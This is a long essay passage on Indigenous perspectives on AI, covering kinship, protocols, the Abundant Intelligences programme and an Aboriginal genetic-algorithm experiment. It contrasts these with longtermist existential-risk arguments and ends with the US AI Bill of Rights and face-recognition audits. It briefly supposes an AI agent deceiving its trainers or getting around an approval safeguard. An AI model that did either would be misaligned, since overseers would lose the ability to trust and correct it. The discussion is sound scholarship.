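Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian, starts from the story of Hāloa, a stillborn child. Taro, the Hawaiian staple food, grew from his buried body, and his parents gave his name to their next child. Taro is therefore an elder brother who feeds the family, and the family looks after him in return. Arista writes AI as *ʻĀIna*, a pun on *ʻāina*, the land that nourishes people. She judges a relationship by whether it is *pono* (correct, balanced and beneficial), so an AI system that works perfectly could still fail her test. At present, she argues, AI increases the wealth and *mana* (power or life force) of its developers and threatens what the earth can sustain.

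Archer Pechawis, a Plains Cree artist, draws on *wahkohtowin*, a circle of kinship in which everything has a place. Cree classes things as animate or inanimate, and the boundary can move. A toy may be inanimate until a child plays with it, and a record player is animate while a television is inanimate. In early 2018 Pechawis suggested to his mostly Native dinner guests that AI systems might be kin. Most of them opposed the idea, some vehemently, and one later wrote to him that AI was already an exploitative, capitalist technology. The Cree language keeper Keith Goulet immediately considered how to address an AI. A younger one would be *nisîmis*, a younger brother or sister. He would accept an AI as kin only with a proviso, and remarked that he would treat a baby giraffe differently from his baby grandchild.

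Suzanne Kite, a Lakota artist, writes about *wakȟáŋ*, the sacred, which people cannot understand. In Lakota cosmology, spirits come from elsewhere and humans can't make them, so an engineer could never create a machine's spirit, though the machine might already contain one. Kite's grandfather speaks of stones as ancestors who see, know and want to help. Computers are made partly of minerals, so for Kite a relationship with AI is also a relationship with the mines. She also describes the *huŋká*, a ceremony that makes two people relatives. A candidate should be ready to give away everything he owns, so buying access to an AI would not meet the ceremony's standard for kinship.

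Pechawis comes closest to the debate on existential risk. He writes that he is "not worried about rogue hyper-intelligences going Skynet", but he fears very powerful systems that work for governments and corporations and act on the values that led to genocide against Indigenous peoples. Unlike Gebru and her co-authors, who called powerful digital minds imaginary, Pechawis assumes they will arrive.

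His first remedy is for Indigenous people to develop AI themselves, with programming languages grounded in Cree and other Indigenous thought. He concedes that they make up only about 5% of Canada's population and 2% of the US population, so they would produce a tiny fraction of the world's AI. He therefore also suggests teaching Indigenous languages and values to any self-aware AI that is curious about people. This doesn't fit the danger he describes. If the danger is that a system obeys a bad master, the system could learn Cree and still carry out that master's orders.

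### What the 2019 workshops produced

Jason Edward Lewis, the essay's lead author and a professor at Concordia University in Montreal, then helped organise two workshops on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu. Thirty-five people from Hawaiʻi, New Zealand, Australia and North America, most of them Indigenous, accepted invitations. They met in March 2019 and again from late May. The result was the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), a collection of guidelines, essays, stories, poems and notes on software.

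"Protocol" has several meanings in the collection. In many Indigenous settings it means the customary rules for starting, keeping up and changing a relationship, whether at a ceremony or between a grandparent and a grandchild. Computer scientists use the word for a standard that lets machines exchange data, and biologists use it for the steps of an experiment. The working group points out that computing standards also contain ideas about proper behaviour, such as what counts as data and what counts as a successful transaction. In the group's view, developers who think they are making a product are also making a relationship they need to look after.

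The group offers seven guidelines, in no order of importance. Developers should design each AI system with a particular community, and the system should be accountable to that community first. It should also account for how humans and non-humans depend on one another. Rules for governing AI, including rules about what rights AI systems have, should come from Indigenous protocols. Developers should recognise that all software expresses a culture, and should leave communities in control of their data. They should also act ethically and do no harm throughout a machine's life, from the extraction of its materials to their return to the earth.

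Kite's contribution to the paper uses the steps for building a sweat lodge as a guide to building computer hardware, and ends with questions that the makers should ask at every stage. A manufacturer could use such questions to choose a better mine without claiming that the mine is harmless. This makes her contribution more usable than "do no harm", which, taken literally, would rule out almost every computer because mining damages land.

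At the second workshop, an all-Indigenous team of five spent five days making a prototype app called Hua Kiʻi, which was meant to recognise objects and supply the Hawaiian words for them. The team worked with Hawaiian language keepers from the start, but still had to use existing software based on non-Indigenous assumptions about how language is used, and digital dictionaries with flaws dating from colonial times. Hua Kiʻi was distinctive mainly for who made it, who checked the words and what it was for.

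Michael Running Wolf, an engineer on the team, added a short story set in a future sovereign Hawaiian queendom. Every visitor must use an AI guide called Kuanoʻo. The state penalises people who speak languages other than Hawaiian in most public settings, and uses social credit scores to encourage respectful behaviour. Although the story isn't a policy proposal, it challenges the view that Indigenous control is enough to make a system benign. The Zero Trust framework would ban social scoring by anyone, and a tourist would have the same grounds to object to constant surveillance by a Hawaiian state as by a technology company.

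### Aboriginal marriage rules in a genetic algorithm

The clearest technical experiment came from Australia. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group lists an online incubator that Angie Abdilla, a designer and palawa-trawlwoolway woman, organised there from 1 to 6 March 2021. *Out of the Black Box*, by Abdilla, Kelleher and colleagues, describes how they turned an Aboriginal kinship system into a rule for breeding algorithms.

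A genetic algorithm keeps a population of possible solutions to a problem, combines some of them to produce offspring, and repeats the process. After several generations the solutions tend to become too alike, and the search stops finding better ones. Abdilla and colleagues say that the marriage rules of the Murri peoples of Queensland and New South Wales kept small populations genetically healthy for millennia. The rules divide everyone into four groups. A male from group 1 pairs only with a female from group 4, and their offspring is either a male of group 4 or a female of group 2, with equal probability. Three similar rules cover the other pairings, so nobody can pair within their own group.

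The team gave the rules to non-Indigenous programmers at a specialist laboratory, partly to see what would go wrong without an Indigenous person in control. The programmers left out death, then had to cull the solutions as they multiplied, keeping the most diverse and the fastest. They also used a random rule to limit how many females mated. When several groups died out, the programmers refilled them with random solutions. The system did no better than random selection.

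In the next attempt, each group came from a different part of the range of possible solutions, and members were removed after three generations. This made the solutions more diverse but the search slower, a common trade-off in this kind of computing. The team could not find a birth rate that kept the population stable. Abdilla and colleagues explain that such knowledge belongs to women, and that the only member of their team briefing the programmers was a man.

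The researchers mainly conclude that Indigenous knowledge has little use outside its setting, because the marriage rules depend on the rest of the kinship system, on land and on women's knowledge. They had predicted that the experiment would fail unless Indigenous people made decisions throughout, and they treat the failure as confirmation. A simpler explanation is that the programmers coded an incomplete rule, which would have failed whoever wrote it. To tell the two explanations apart, the team would need to have Aboriginal experts direct a full version and compare it with both random selection and the best existing methods. Since the early 1990s, programmers have used rules that stop similar solutions from mating. The researchers claim no breakthrough, and the paper gives no scores, so nobody can tell how large the gain in diversity was.

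### The programme and its timetable

Abundant Intelligences grew out of the working group. Lewis directs it with Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori linguist at Massey University in New Zealand. The programme's page lists 48 researchers and collaborators at 13 universities and research institutes and eight community organisations.

Local groups called pods, of which there were four in 2024, carry out most of the Abundant Intelligences programme's work. The Hawaiian pod is designing tools for looking after soil, and another, in western and central Canada, wants AI systems to learn from Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee stories. The New Zealand pod, supported by Te Hiku Media, uses Māori discussion gatherings to shape software for language, health and genealogy. Kite's pod at Bard College in New York State works on Lakota art, dreams and wearable devices.

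Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) claim in *Abundant intelligences*, their account of the programme, that AI has an epistemology problem, not an ethics problem. Epistemology is the study of what counts as knowledge and how people acquire it. The three argue that engineers build into AI the assumptions that a user is an individual who puts her own well-being first, that text does not need context, and that culture is secondary. A company that adds an ethics review at the end leaves these assumptions in place.

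The claim explains some failures well. For example, a program that treats every housing applicant as a separate individual won't account for three generations of a family sharing one income. But the claim that there is no ethics problem goes too far. The firm that underpaid content moderators in Nairobi could have seen that this was wrong without a better theory of knowledge.

The programme studies how existing computing methods can fit into Indigenous knowledge systems, what new methods could help Indigenous communities flourish, and how the results could make AI in general more humane. It divides the work into three "axes" that all run for the full six years, but the emphasis moves from one to the next.

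| Axis | Work | Years of main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Integrations | Finding ways for Indigenous knowledge holders and AI researchers to work together | March 2023 to February 2025 |
| Imaginaries | Workshops, art and speculative designs for AI that communities would want | March 2025 to February 2027 |
| Intelligences | Technical problems and prototypes | March 2027 to February 2029 |

The 2024 paper is one of the programme's early outputs and sets out a research agenda more than results. In *Making space for Indigenous AI*, an Eastern Door interview from the months after the paper appeared, Lewis said the team had spent most of the past year "putting the plumbing in place", which meant hiring people and writing policies. Members had also spent about two weeks travelling through New Zealand to get to know one another. In October 2026 the programme is in its fourth year, so by its own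 timetable, its main work on prototypes is still five months away. It is too early to judge the programme by its software, but we can already ask what kind of software could support its claims.

### Why they build AI

Lewis told The Eastern Door that "AI is going to happen", and that ignoring it would go badly for Indigenous people. He would like them to build their own table instead of fighting for a place at someone else's. In *AI*, an essay from the position paper, Whaanga discusses a colleague's question of whether AI is a revolution or the new colonizer. He leaves the question open but wants Indigenous people to help write the global standards, most of which hardly mention them.

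Scholars who practise refusal could object that every AI company says "AI is going to happen". Gebru and her co-authors rejected the idea that people can choose only how fast AI develops. Lewis and his colleagues could reply, more modestly, that peoples who make up a few per cent of a country's population can't stop the industry by staying out of it, and that in the meantime they need people who understand the technology. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez also say they want the same just and sustainable systems as people who call for less computing.

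The programme allows for refusal. Communities keep the rights to their knowledge and share decisions about its use, in line with the CARE principles. The Australian team had a similar idea, a "blackfella box" for knowledge that outsiders may not see. A community that has learned how machine learning works is also better able to refuse a particular project, because it knows what it would be giving away.

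### The quarrel with Legg and Hutter

The programme's main theoretical target is a 2007 definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence as an agent's general "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is a weighted sum of the rewards an agent could expect in every environment that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments have more weight, which halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment.

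Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez like that this ties intelligence to an environment. They object that it still makes intelligence the property of one self-contained agent, although every agent enters an existing web of relations. On their account, intelligence belongs to those relations, and a community decides which actions count as intelligent. A Hawaiian farmer's skill, for instance, would lie partly in the soil, in the chants that preserve its history and in the neighbours who share the water.

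Under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, an agent could be hopeless with people and still get a high score. A defender could point out that an environment may contain neighbours and chants, and that an agent who ignores them will score badly there. But the formula gives less weight to environments that take more bits to describe, so a taro field counts for almost nothing next to a trivial game. This objection applies more to the definition than to the systems on sale. Nobody trains AI with the formula, since no computer could calculate it, and language models absorb a good deal of culture, though unevenly, from text that people wrote for one another.

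The paper also criticises the definition's origins. Legg and Hutter cite a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994, which claimed that racial groups cluster at different levels of IQ. She had sent it to 131 researchers, of whom 52 signed and 48 refused. Like Gebru and Torres's argument from eugenicist origins, this doesn't count against the formula itself, which contains nothing about race. But Gottfredson's statement shows that people have used a single scale of intelligence to compare racial groups, which is a reason to ask whether AI researchers need one.

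### Different algorithms or different uses?

The Hawaiian soil project is a good test of what the relational account changes in practice. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez write that existing AI tools for farmers focus on productivity, while the pod wants to support a reciprocal relationship between people and soil. Suppose two teams start with the same neural network and learning algorithm. One trains the network to predict next year's harvest. The other trains it to predict soil health in thirty years, and adds records of how Hawaiians once managed the same valley. A farmer would get different advice from the two models.

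The second model is a different tool from the first, because no farmer could get its advice by using the first model more respectfully. But it is not a new kind of intelligence. An agronomist with no interest in Hawaiian thought could also choose soil health as a target, though she would probably not know what to look for in the chants.

The programme's plans for multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs interact, are more likely to produce new algorithms. The researchers want agents that set goals by consensus and learn by watching one another. Mainstream researchers already build agents that share a reward or reach agreement, so the pods would have to show what Indigenous knowledge adds. JSwarm, a language for directing swarms of machines, is a precedent. Engineers modelled it on Jingulu, an Aboriginal language, and Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez cite it in a warning about researchers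 who take traditional knowledge for their own purposes. Indigenous knowledge can evidently change a technical design even when others are the ones who benefit.

The Australian result is a harder problem for the programme. If marriage rules stop working once programmers remove them from land and kinship, then lessons from a Hawaiian valley may not improve AI in general, which is the aim of the third research question. The programme's method includes a step in which knowledge holders and engineers "formalize" what a community knows so that a computer can process it, and the Australian team lost what made the rules work at this same step. Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez say their most serious risk is that the two ways of knowing may be too far apart, but that it would be worth finding out where the limit lies. The second research question could still have a good answer, since a tool that helps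 one valley doesn't need to work anywhere else.

### Who answers for a machine that is kin?

Abdilla and colleagues knew the 2018 essay but disagreed with it. "Algorithms are not our kin", they write, and an automated system has no more agency than a toaster. They argue that the agency lies in the worldview of whoever made the algorithm. Gebru and her co-authors take a similar view in their reply to the pause letter.

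The Australians explored the difficulty with a thought experiment called Brother Fridge. A smart fridge knows what its owner wants and never judges him, so he comes to treat it as a sibling. His niece might then have to call it Uncle, and rules of respect might keep her from taking food that the family would normally share. In many Aboriginal communities, a man must also avoid exchanging goods directly with his mother-in-law. The team asked whether the family should punish the man or the fridge if the fridge gives her his yoghurt. The man didn't design the fridge, and the manufacturer takes no part in the family's decision.

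Defenders of kinship can reply that relatives have more duties to one another than strangers do. Arista objects that AI developers take too much, and Kite traces responsibility all the way back to mining. Neither account excuses manufacturers, who would still be responsible for harm their AI causes, as parents are for damage their children do.

The reply works for a small community that builds its own system and knows who is responsible for it. It works less well for a company with millions of customers, which would welcome their thinking of its chatbot as family but would still be free to change or delete it. The position paper says that AI *systems* should be responsible and accountable to communities, and a company could use that wording to avoid responsibility itself. The guideline would be safer if it named the developer, and this change wouldn't require giving up the idea of kinship.

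Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez write that deciding how AI systems fit among other beings becomes more urgent as the systems gain autonomy and agency. They look to Indigenous protocols for dealing with non-human beings, and want humans to stay involved in training AI agents. They don't discuss an agent that deceives its trainers. The 2018 essay recommends covenants with other forms of life, which need both sides to agree, and people can't yet reliably check whether a machine intends to keep its side.

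The Australian incubator came closer to a safeguard. Its members suggested that rules of avoidance between in-laws could inspire software that stops at certain kinds of decision until a qualified person approves them. The team put the idea aside to work on marriage rules. Such an approval rule would suit an AI agent with access to a bank account or a power grid, if the agent could not get around it.

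## Indigenous duties to future generations compared with longtermism

Lewis and his colleagues also extend kinship through time, to ancestors and to people not yet born. Longtermists give the unborn even more weight, and some name Indigenous traditions as forerunners. But the two groups care about future people for different reasons, and could give opposite advice about the same AI project. This comparison combines separate debates, because the Indigenous writers discussed here were addressing government, land and climate change, not responding to longtermists.

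### The expected-value argument

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom begins with a cautious estimate of how many people could live in the future. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) more lives. The estimate leaves out space settlers and conscious software, which would add far more.

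An expected value is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a project that lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸), is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly make no difference.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare such projects with insecticide-treated bednets, one of the best known ways to help people soon. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They then ask what $100 would achieve under three estimates of how many people are still to come. The lowest assumes that people never leave the Earth and survive for about as long as a typical mammal species.

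| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10²⁴ are to come | If 10¹⁸ are to come | If 10¹⁴ are to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On these assumptions, the spending would lower the risk by one in 100,000, and each $100 would buy a ten-millionth of that reduction.

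AI safety is the only one of the three that does better than bednets on every estimate, but it also has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard data to guide the calculation. Someone who assumed 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001% chance of catastrophe and an equally small effect from spending would prefer bednets. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination of assumptions unreasonable but accept that the issue is contentious. Their case also depends on few people working on AI safety, and research in the field has grown quickly since 2021.

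Most effects of an action fade or become unpredictable within decades. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that tend to last for a very long time once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example. Another is a dictatorship that gets the first superintelligent AI, uses it to crush all opposition and then hands power to a machine with the same goals. If people can make such a state less likely now, their work could still affect the world in a million years.

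### Persistent risk and tiny probabilities

Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that longtermists have inflated these values. One reason is that surviving one danger does not protect people from the next. Toby Ord, himself a longtermist, puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, people who survived this one could expect about five more. At ten billion lives a century, that makes 50 billion future lives, and Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would save 500 of them in expectation, rather than a hundred million.

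Ord thinks that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall once people learn to manage new technologies. He may be right, but nearly all of the enormous value depends on this prediction, and nobody has much evidence for it yet.

The small probabilities are a separate difficulty. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. They think this is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

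Anyone who rejects such gambles also has a problem. In a long series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning and a much bigger prize than the one before, a person who accepts the first and refuses the last must at some point turn down a slightly riskier gamble, however large its prize. Greaves and MacAskill add that a society spending $1 billion on AI safety would not be betting on absurd odds. On their figures, the spending would change the odds by one in 100,000, which is ten times the risk of death on a 35-mile cycle ride, for which people sensibly wear a helmet. The two are less sure about individuals, since on the same figures a $10,000 donation would change the odds by one in ten billion.

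### The Great Law and the seventh generation

The best-known Indigenous teaching about the future comes from the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, whose homelands lie in what is now New York State. Their constitution, the Great Law of Peace, united the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca nations before Europeans arrived. It has no official written version. According to *The Constitution of the Five Nations* (Parker, 1916), certain chiefs made a point of learning the law and passed it on by word of mouth.

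Murphy's *About the Iroquois Constitution* reproduces the text that Parker published. In it, a new chief is told at his installation that his skin must be seven spans thick, so that anger and criticism cannot hurt him, and that he must think of people not yet born, "whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground". The number seven in this passage refers only to his skin. *Seventh Generation Sustainability*, an essay from the National Association of Scholars, a conservative American academic group, therefore suggests that the famous rule about seven generations is a modern myth, perhaps a confused memory of the thick skin.

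The essay is right about Parker's text, but Parker printed an English version of an oral law, and chiefs could have handed down teachings that he left out. In "An Iroquois Perspective" (1980), the Onondaga faithkeeper Oren Lyons wrote that chiefs receive a mandate to relate every decision to the welfare of the seventh future generation. Lyons's essay is good evidence of what Haudenosaunee leaders teach today, but it cannot show how long they have specified seven generations.

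Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux scholar, counted the seven generations differently from Lyons, as those a person might know, from great-grandparents to great-grandchildren. At 25 years per generation, Deloria's count extends about 75 years ahead and Lyons's about 175.

Parker's text gives more detail about who decides. The Mohawk and Seneca chiefs consider a question first, and the Oneida and Cayuga chiefs second. Each side must decide unanimously. The Onondaga chiefs then confirm the result or settle a disagreement. Women of certain families choose the chiefs and can have them removed, and women own the land. Foreign nations may speak in the council only to answer a question. An eagle sits at the top of the tree that symbolises the peace, watching for distant danger so that it can warn the people.

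### Guardianship of a particular place

Kaitiakitanga, the Māori guardianship after which Te Hiku Media named its licence, also combines care for the future with authority over land. The Māori anthropologist Merata Kawharu explained in 2000 that it involves a group's authority over its area and its ties to its ancestors, as well as protecting nature. Guardians can use a *rāhui*, a temporary ban, to stop people gathering shellfish from a depleted beach, for example. They give up food now so that their grandchildren will have some. Only people with authority over the beach can close it, so the duty belongs to a specific group and concerns a specific place.

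In the unreviewed preprint *Incorporating Indigenous Knowledge Systems into AI Governance*, Ray (2024) proposes applying kaitiakitanga to AI through compulsory Indigenous representation in policymaking and through community-led impact assessments. These measures would give Māori a say, but their representatives would still have to decide how much present generations should give up for future ones.

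### Whyte on peoples who have already lost a world

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher at the University of Michigan, writes about climate change, but much of his argument also applies to warnings about AI. In "Indigenous Science (Fiction) for the Anthropocene" (2018), he objects to stories that always place the disaster in the future. In the nineteenth century the United States forced many Potawatomi from their homelands around the Great Lakes and disrupted much of the way of life that depended on them. Whyte suggests that Potawatomi ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia. He asks what both those ancestors and future descendants would think of today's choices.

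His argument challenges the usual definition of existential risk. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how severely. He classed the genocide of a people as a local risk and added in brackets that this "happened to several Indian nations". He acknowledged its severity by calling it "terminal", but reserved the term "existential" for global disasters. Longtermists need a word for the loss of all humanity, which no genocide has caused, but a disaster they class as local still ended everything the destroyed people could have passed on.

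This history should also interest longtermists because Indigenous peoples know how colonial conquest happened and what survived it. Extinction by AI has no precedent, but the entrenched dictatorship that Greaves and MacAskill describe resembles colonial conquest, in which a society with better weapons took lasting control of others and suppressed their institutions.

In "Against Crisis Epistemology" (2021), Whyte criticises people who treat a threat as both unprecedented and urgent. They expect to learn little from the past because they think the threat is new, and they feel entitled to put ordinary moral concerns aside because they think it is urgent. They may then, for example, build a dam on Indigenous land to limit climate change. Whyte would prefer people to deal with change through relationships they have already built. In a 2020 article, he says these relationships require consent,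 trust, accountability and reciprocity, and warns that nobody can establish these qualities quickly.

Some threats are urgent, and Whyte's argument cannot rule out that a particular one is urgent. During an outbreak of an engineered virus, more people would die if the response waited years for trust to develop. His advice is more useful for preparations made before an emergency, which include most AI policy.

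### Where the accounts differ

The Indigenous accounts have separate columns because they come from different peoples and do not add up to one theory.

| Question | Greaves and MacAskill | The Great Law, with Lyons | Kaitiakitanga | Whyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is owed something? | Everyone who may live, possibly including conscious software | The whole people and its unborn | Later generations, and the land and waters in a group's care | Ancestors, descendants and other relatives |
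| Why? | Their wellbeing counts equally whenever they live | The duty comes with a chief's office | Guardians inherit a place and must pass it on | Kinship creates responsibilities |
| How far ahead? | Millions of years or more | No limit in Parker's text; seven generations for Lyons | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Do past wrongs count? | Mainly through their effects on the future | The passages on the unborn do not discuss them | Guardians must care for what ancestors left | Yes, they shape what people owe now |
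| Do possible people count? | Yes, on the assumptions they start from | The unborn count, but chiefs have no stated duty to increase their number | Later generations count, with no stated duty to create more people | Descendants count, with no stated duty to create more people |
| Who decides? | Whoever controls the money or the career | Councils of chiefs, whom women choose and can remove | People with authority over the place | The peoples affected, through relationships based on consent |

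The difference in time horizons matters less than critics of either side suppose. Greaves and MacAskill start the "far future" about 100 years from now, so Lyons's seven generations extend 75 years into it. They assume that $1 billion would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one in 100,000. About 8 billion people are alive today, and at the current rate some 23 billion more will be born within 175 years. Among these 31 billion people, the money would save about 310,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $3,200 per life, which is slightly less than saving a life with bednets costs. If only people now alive are counted, the cost is $12,500 per life. Anyone who accepts this assumption therefore has good reason to pay for AI safety without considering people born after about 2200.

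The disagreement about possible people is deeper. Greaves and MacAskill start from total utilitarianism, on which a world with more happy people is better, other things being equal. Extinction would therefore forfeit the value of every life that would have followed. Haudenosaunee chiefs must consider the unborn, but that duty doesn't require them to ensure that their people have as many descendants as possible. This disagreement affects the argument about extinction more than the one about dictatorship, since billions of people could live under a permanent dictatorship and would suffer whether or not adding happy people makes the world better. A small nation may still care a great deal about having any descendants at all, because its language and ceremonies would end without people to keep them.

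Longtermism accounts better for strangers' interests. Outsiders who accept the Great Law may shelter under its tree, but the chiefs answer to their own people. A council could approve a factory that would employ its own people's grandchildren but pollute a river that other people's grandchildren would drink from. Greaves and MacAskill would count both sets of grandchildren equally.

Longtermism does worse with debts from the past. In *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, Kessler (2024) argues that longtermism's vast imagined future makes the past look trivial and justifies moving resources away from vulnerable people, including Indigenous peoples. He quotes the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who thought in 2013 that saving a life in a rich country might be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries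 innovate more. An impartial theory can thus evidently give priority to saving people in wealthier countries.

Greaves and MacAskill do not make that claim, and they use malaria nets as their benchmark. But their calculation would rank compensation for stolen land against AI safety by lives saved per dollar. A longtermist who also believes in duties of justice could avoid this by paying the compensation first.

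### Who uses the idea

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill cites the Great Law as evidence that concern for future generations is common sense in many cultures. He quotes its passage on the coming generations and credits the seventh-generation rule to Lyons, a more careful attribution than most people give. The passage supports his general claim that the unborn matter, but not the stronger view that their interests usually decide what is best, because chiefs must also attend to the present.

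The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo learned in the United States of the Haudenosaunee principle of considering the seventh generation, and used it to design public meetings. In the town of Yahaba, some residents put on robes and argued as if they were living in 2060. The method lets residents represent later generations in a town's decisions, but it leaves out the Haudenosaunee clans, the land and the women who can remove a bad chief.

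Opponents of longtermism borrow the idea too. In *Seventh Generation vs. (sigh) ‘Longtermism’* (Resilience, 2023), Christopher MacDonald, a translator in South Wales, imagines his own descendants warning him against longtermists. He qualifies his account of Haudenosaunee custom with "I like to believe" and repeats a story that the councils included a spokesperson for future generations. The rules of debate in Parker's text include no such role and assign the duty to every chief. The essay is evidence of what some Europeans want from Indigenous thought and should not be read as an Indigenous reply to longtermism.

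Careless borrowing also conflates peoples who have little in common. Ray's preprint carefully separates Māori from Navajo ideas but describes Angie Abdilla as a Torres Strait Islander, when her people come from Tasmania, at the opposite end of Australia.

### A data centre on Indigenous land

Suppose a company wants to build a large data centre on a Haudenosaunee nation's land, where it would take water from a river and cover a burial ground. The company promises half of the computing power to AI safety research and estimates that this will lower the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. By Bostrom's arithmetic, the project is worth a hundred million lives, which far outweighs any harm to a few thousand people.

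The example resembles real disputes. In 2025 the Tonawanda Seneca Nation went to court over a data centre planned next to its reservation in western New York. The Seneca have faced projects justified by benefits to other people before. In the 1960s the US government flooded about 10,000 acres of their land behind the Kinzua Dam, largely to protect Pittsburgh, despite a 1794 treaty. About 600 people had to move.

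Greaves and MacAskill's argument would not justify taking the land. They claim that people can greatly benefit the far future "without net near-future harm". Their argument about what people ought to do covers choices that break no serious moral rule, such as which charity to support. Building on a nation's land without its consent clearly breaks a serious moral rule.

A careful longtermist would also ask what this site adds. If the company could build elsewhere six months later, using this land gains only six months. More computing power could speed up work on dangerous systems as well as safety research, so the project might increase the risk it is supposed to reduce. Some people who signed the 2023 pause letter would probably oppose it for that reason.

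A council that followed the Great Law would first consider the land and the condition of the river for people not yet born. The company could answer questions but would have no vote. The chiefs would have reason to distrust promises of benefits to others, and readers of Whyte would recognise the claim that an unprecedented danger leaves no time for consent. The council could still agree if the company leased the land, avoided the burial ground, let the nation monitor the water and accepted the nation's right to close the site.

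If the nation refused and another site existed, both sides would reject the company's plan. They could disagree if the nation consented to a data centre that made AI more dangerous. The council might want the rent and the jobs, while a longtermist would object on behalf of people the council does not represent.

The case is hardest when the nation refuses, no other site will do, and strong evidence shows that the data centre would prevent extinction. Some longtermists would override the refusal. Greaves and MacAskill think high enough stakes override minor moral rules, but they allow that some acts may be wrong whatever the stakes, and they don't say whether taking a people's land is one of them. The council would have its own reason to agree to the data centre, since extinction would end the nation's future too.

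The council might still fail to agree in time. In 1777 the Haudenosaunee nations could not agree on a common policy towards the American Revolution, and they fought on both sides. The duty to the unborn also includes no rule for how much the living must give up. A longtermist can offer the council such a rule, but the result would depend on the company's estimate, and nobody can yet measure a change of one in a hundred million in the risk of extinction.

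## The US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Harm-centred research reached the White House in October 2022, when the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper on what people are owed when automated systems make decisions about them. The *Blueprint* had no legal force. A year later, an executive order made some of its recommendations compulsory for federal agencies, but a new president revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025.

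### Five principles and their exceptions

The Blueprint covers any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, their opportunities or their access to essential services. A simple scoring formula that decides who gets a flat therefore falls within its scope. It sets out five principles:

- Safe and effective systems: developers should consult the people affected, test a system before release and be prepared not to release it. Hundreds of American hospitals installed a program to predict sepsis that performed worse than its maker claimed and tired staff with false alarms.
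- Protection from algorithmic discrimination: developers should check a system's results for different groups and publish what they find. One healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs to predict their needs. Black patients had received less care and so had cost less, and the algorithm scored them as less needy than white patients who were equally ill.
- Data privacy: organisations should collect only the data a task requires, and ask permission in plain language.
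- Notice and explanation: people should know when a system is in use and why it produced a particular result.
- Human alternatives: people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach someone who can fix a mistake.

White House OSTP's *About this Document* includes a legal disclaimer that the Blueprint is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy", so a tenant rejected by a screening program could not rely on it in court. The disclaimer also exempts any lawful activity of the police and the intelligence agencies. For example, police could withhold notice that they were using an automated system to protect their sources and methods, and defence agencies were to follow their own ethical frameworks. The Record reported that ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted the government to enforce the same rights in policing and national security, where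 she said the harms were more common and more severe for marginalised groups.

### "Gender Shades" and the audits that followed

Some of the best-known research behind these concerns is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the study of face-analysis programs mentioned at the start. About 80% of the faces in one existing set of test photographs, and 86% in another, were lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a new set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They labelled each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin, and counted the upper three types as darker. They then used products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ to classify the person in each picture as a man or a woman.

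The best product was right about 94% of the time overall, but error rates varied widely by skin type and gender. No product's error rate for lighter-skinned men exceeded 0.8%, while the rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% (Microsoft), 34.5% (Face++) and 34.7% (IBM). According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), earlier researchers had used geography as a stand-in for race, and none had analysed skin type and gender together.

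*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a follow-up in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had responded by releasing better versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women. Similarly, *Saving Face* (2020) found that Clarifai's gender classifier, which nobody had publicly audited before, had notably larger gaps than its competitors' classifiers. Public audits evidently persuade companies to fix what auditors measure, but they have little effect on products they don't name.

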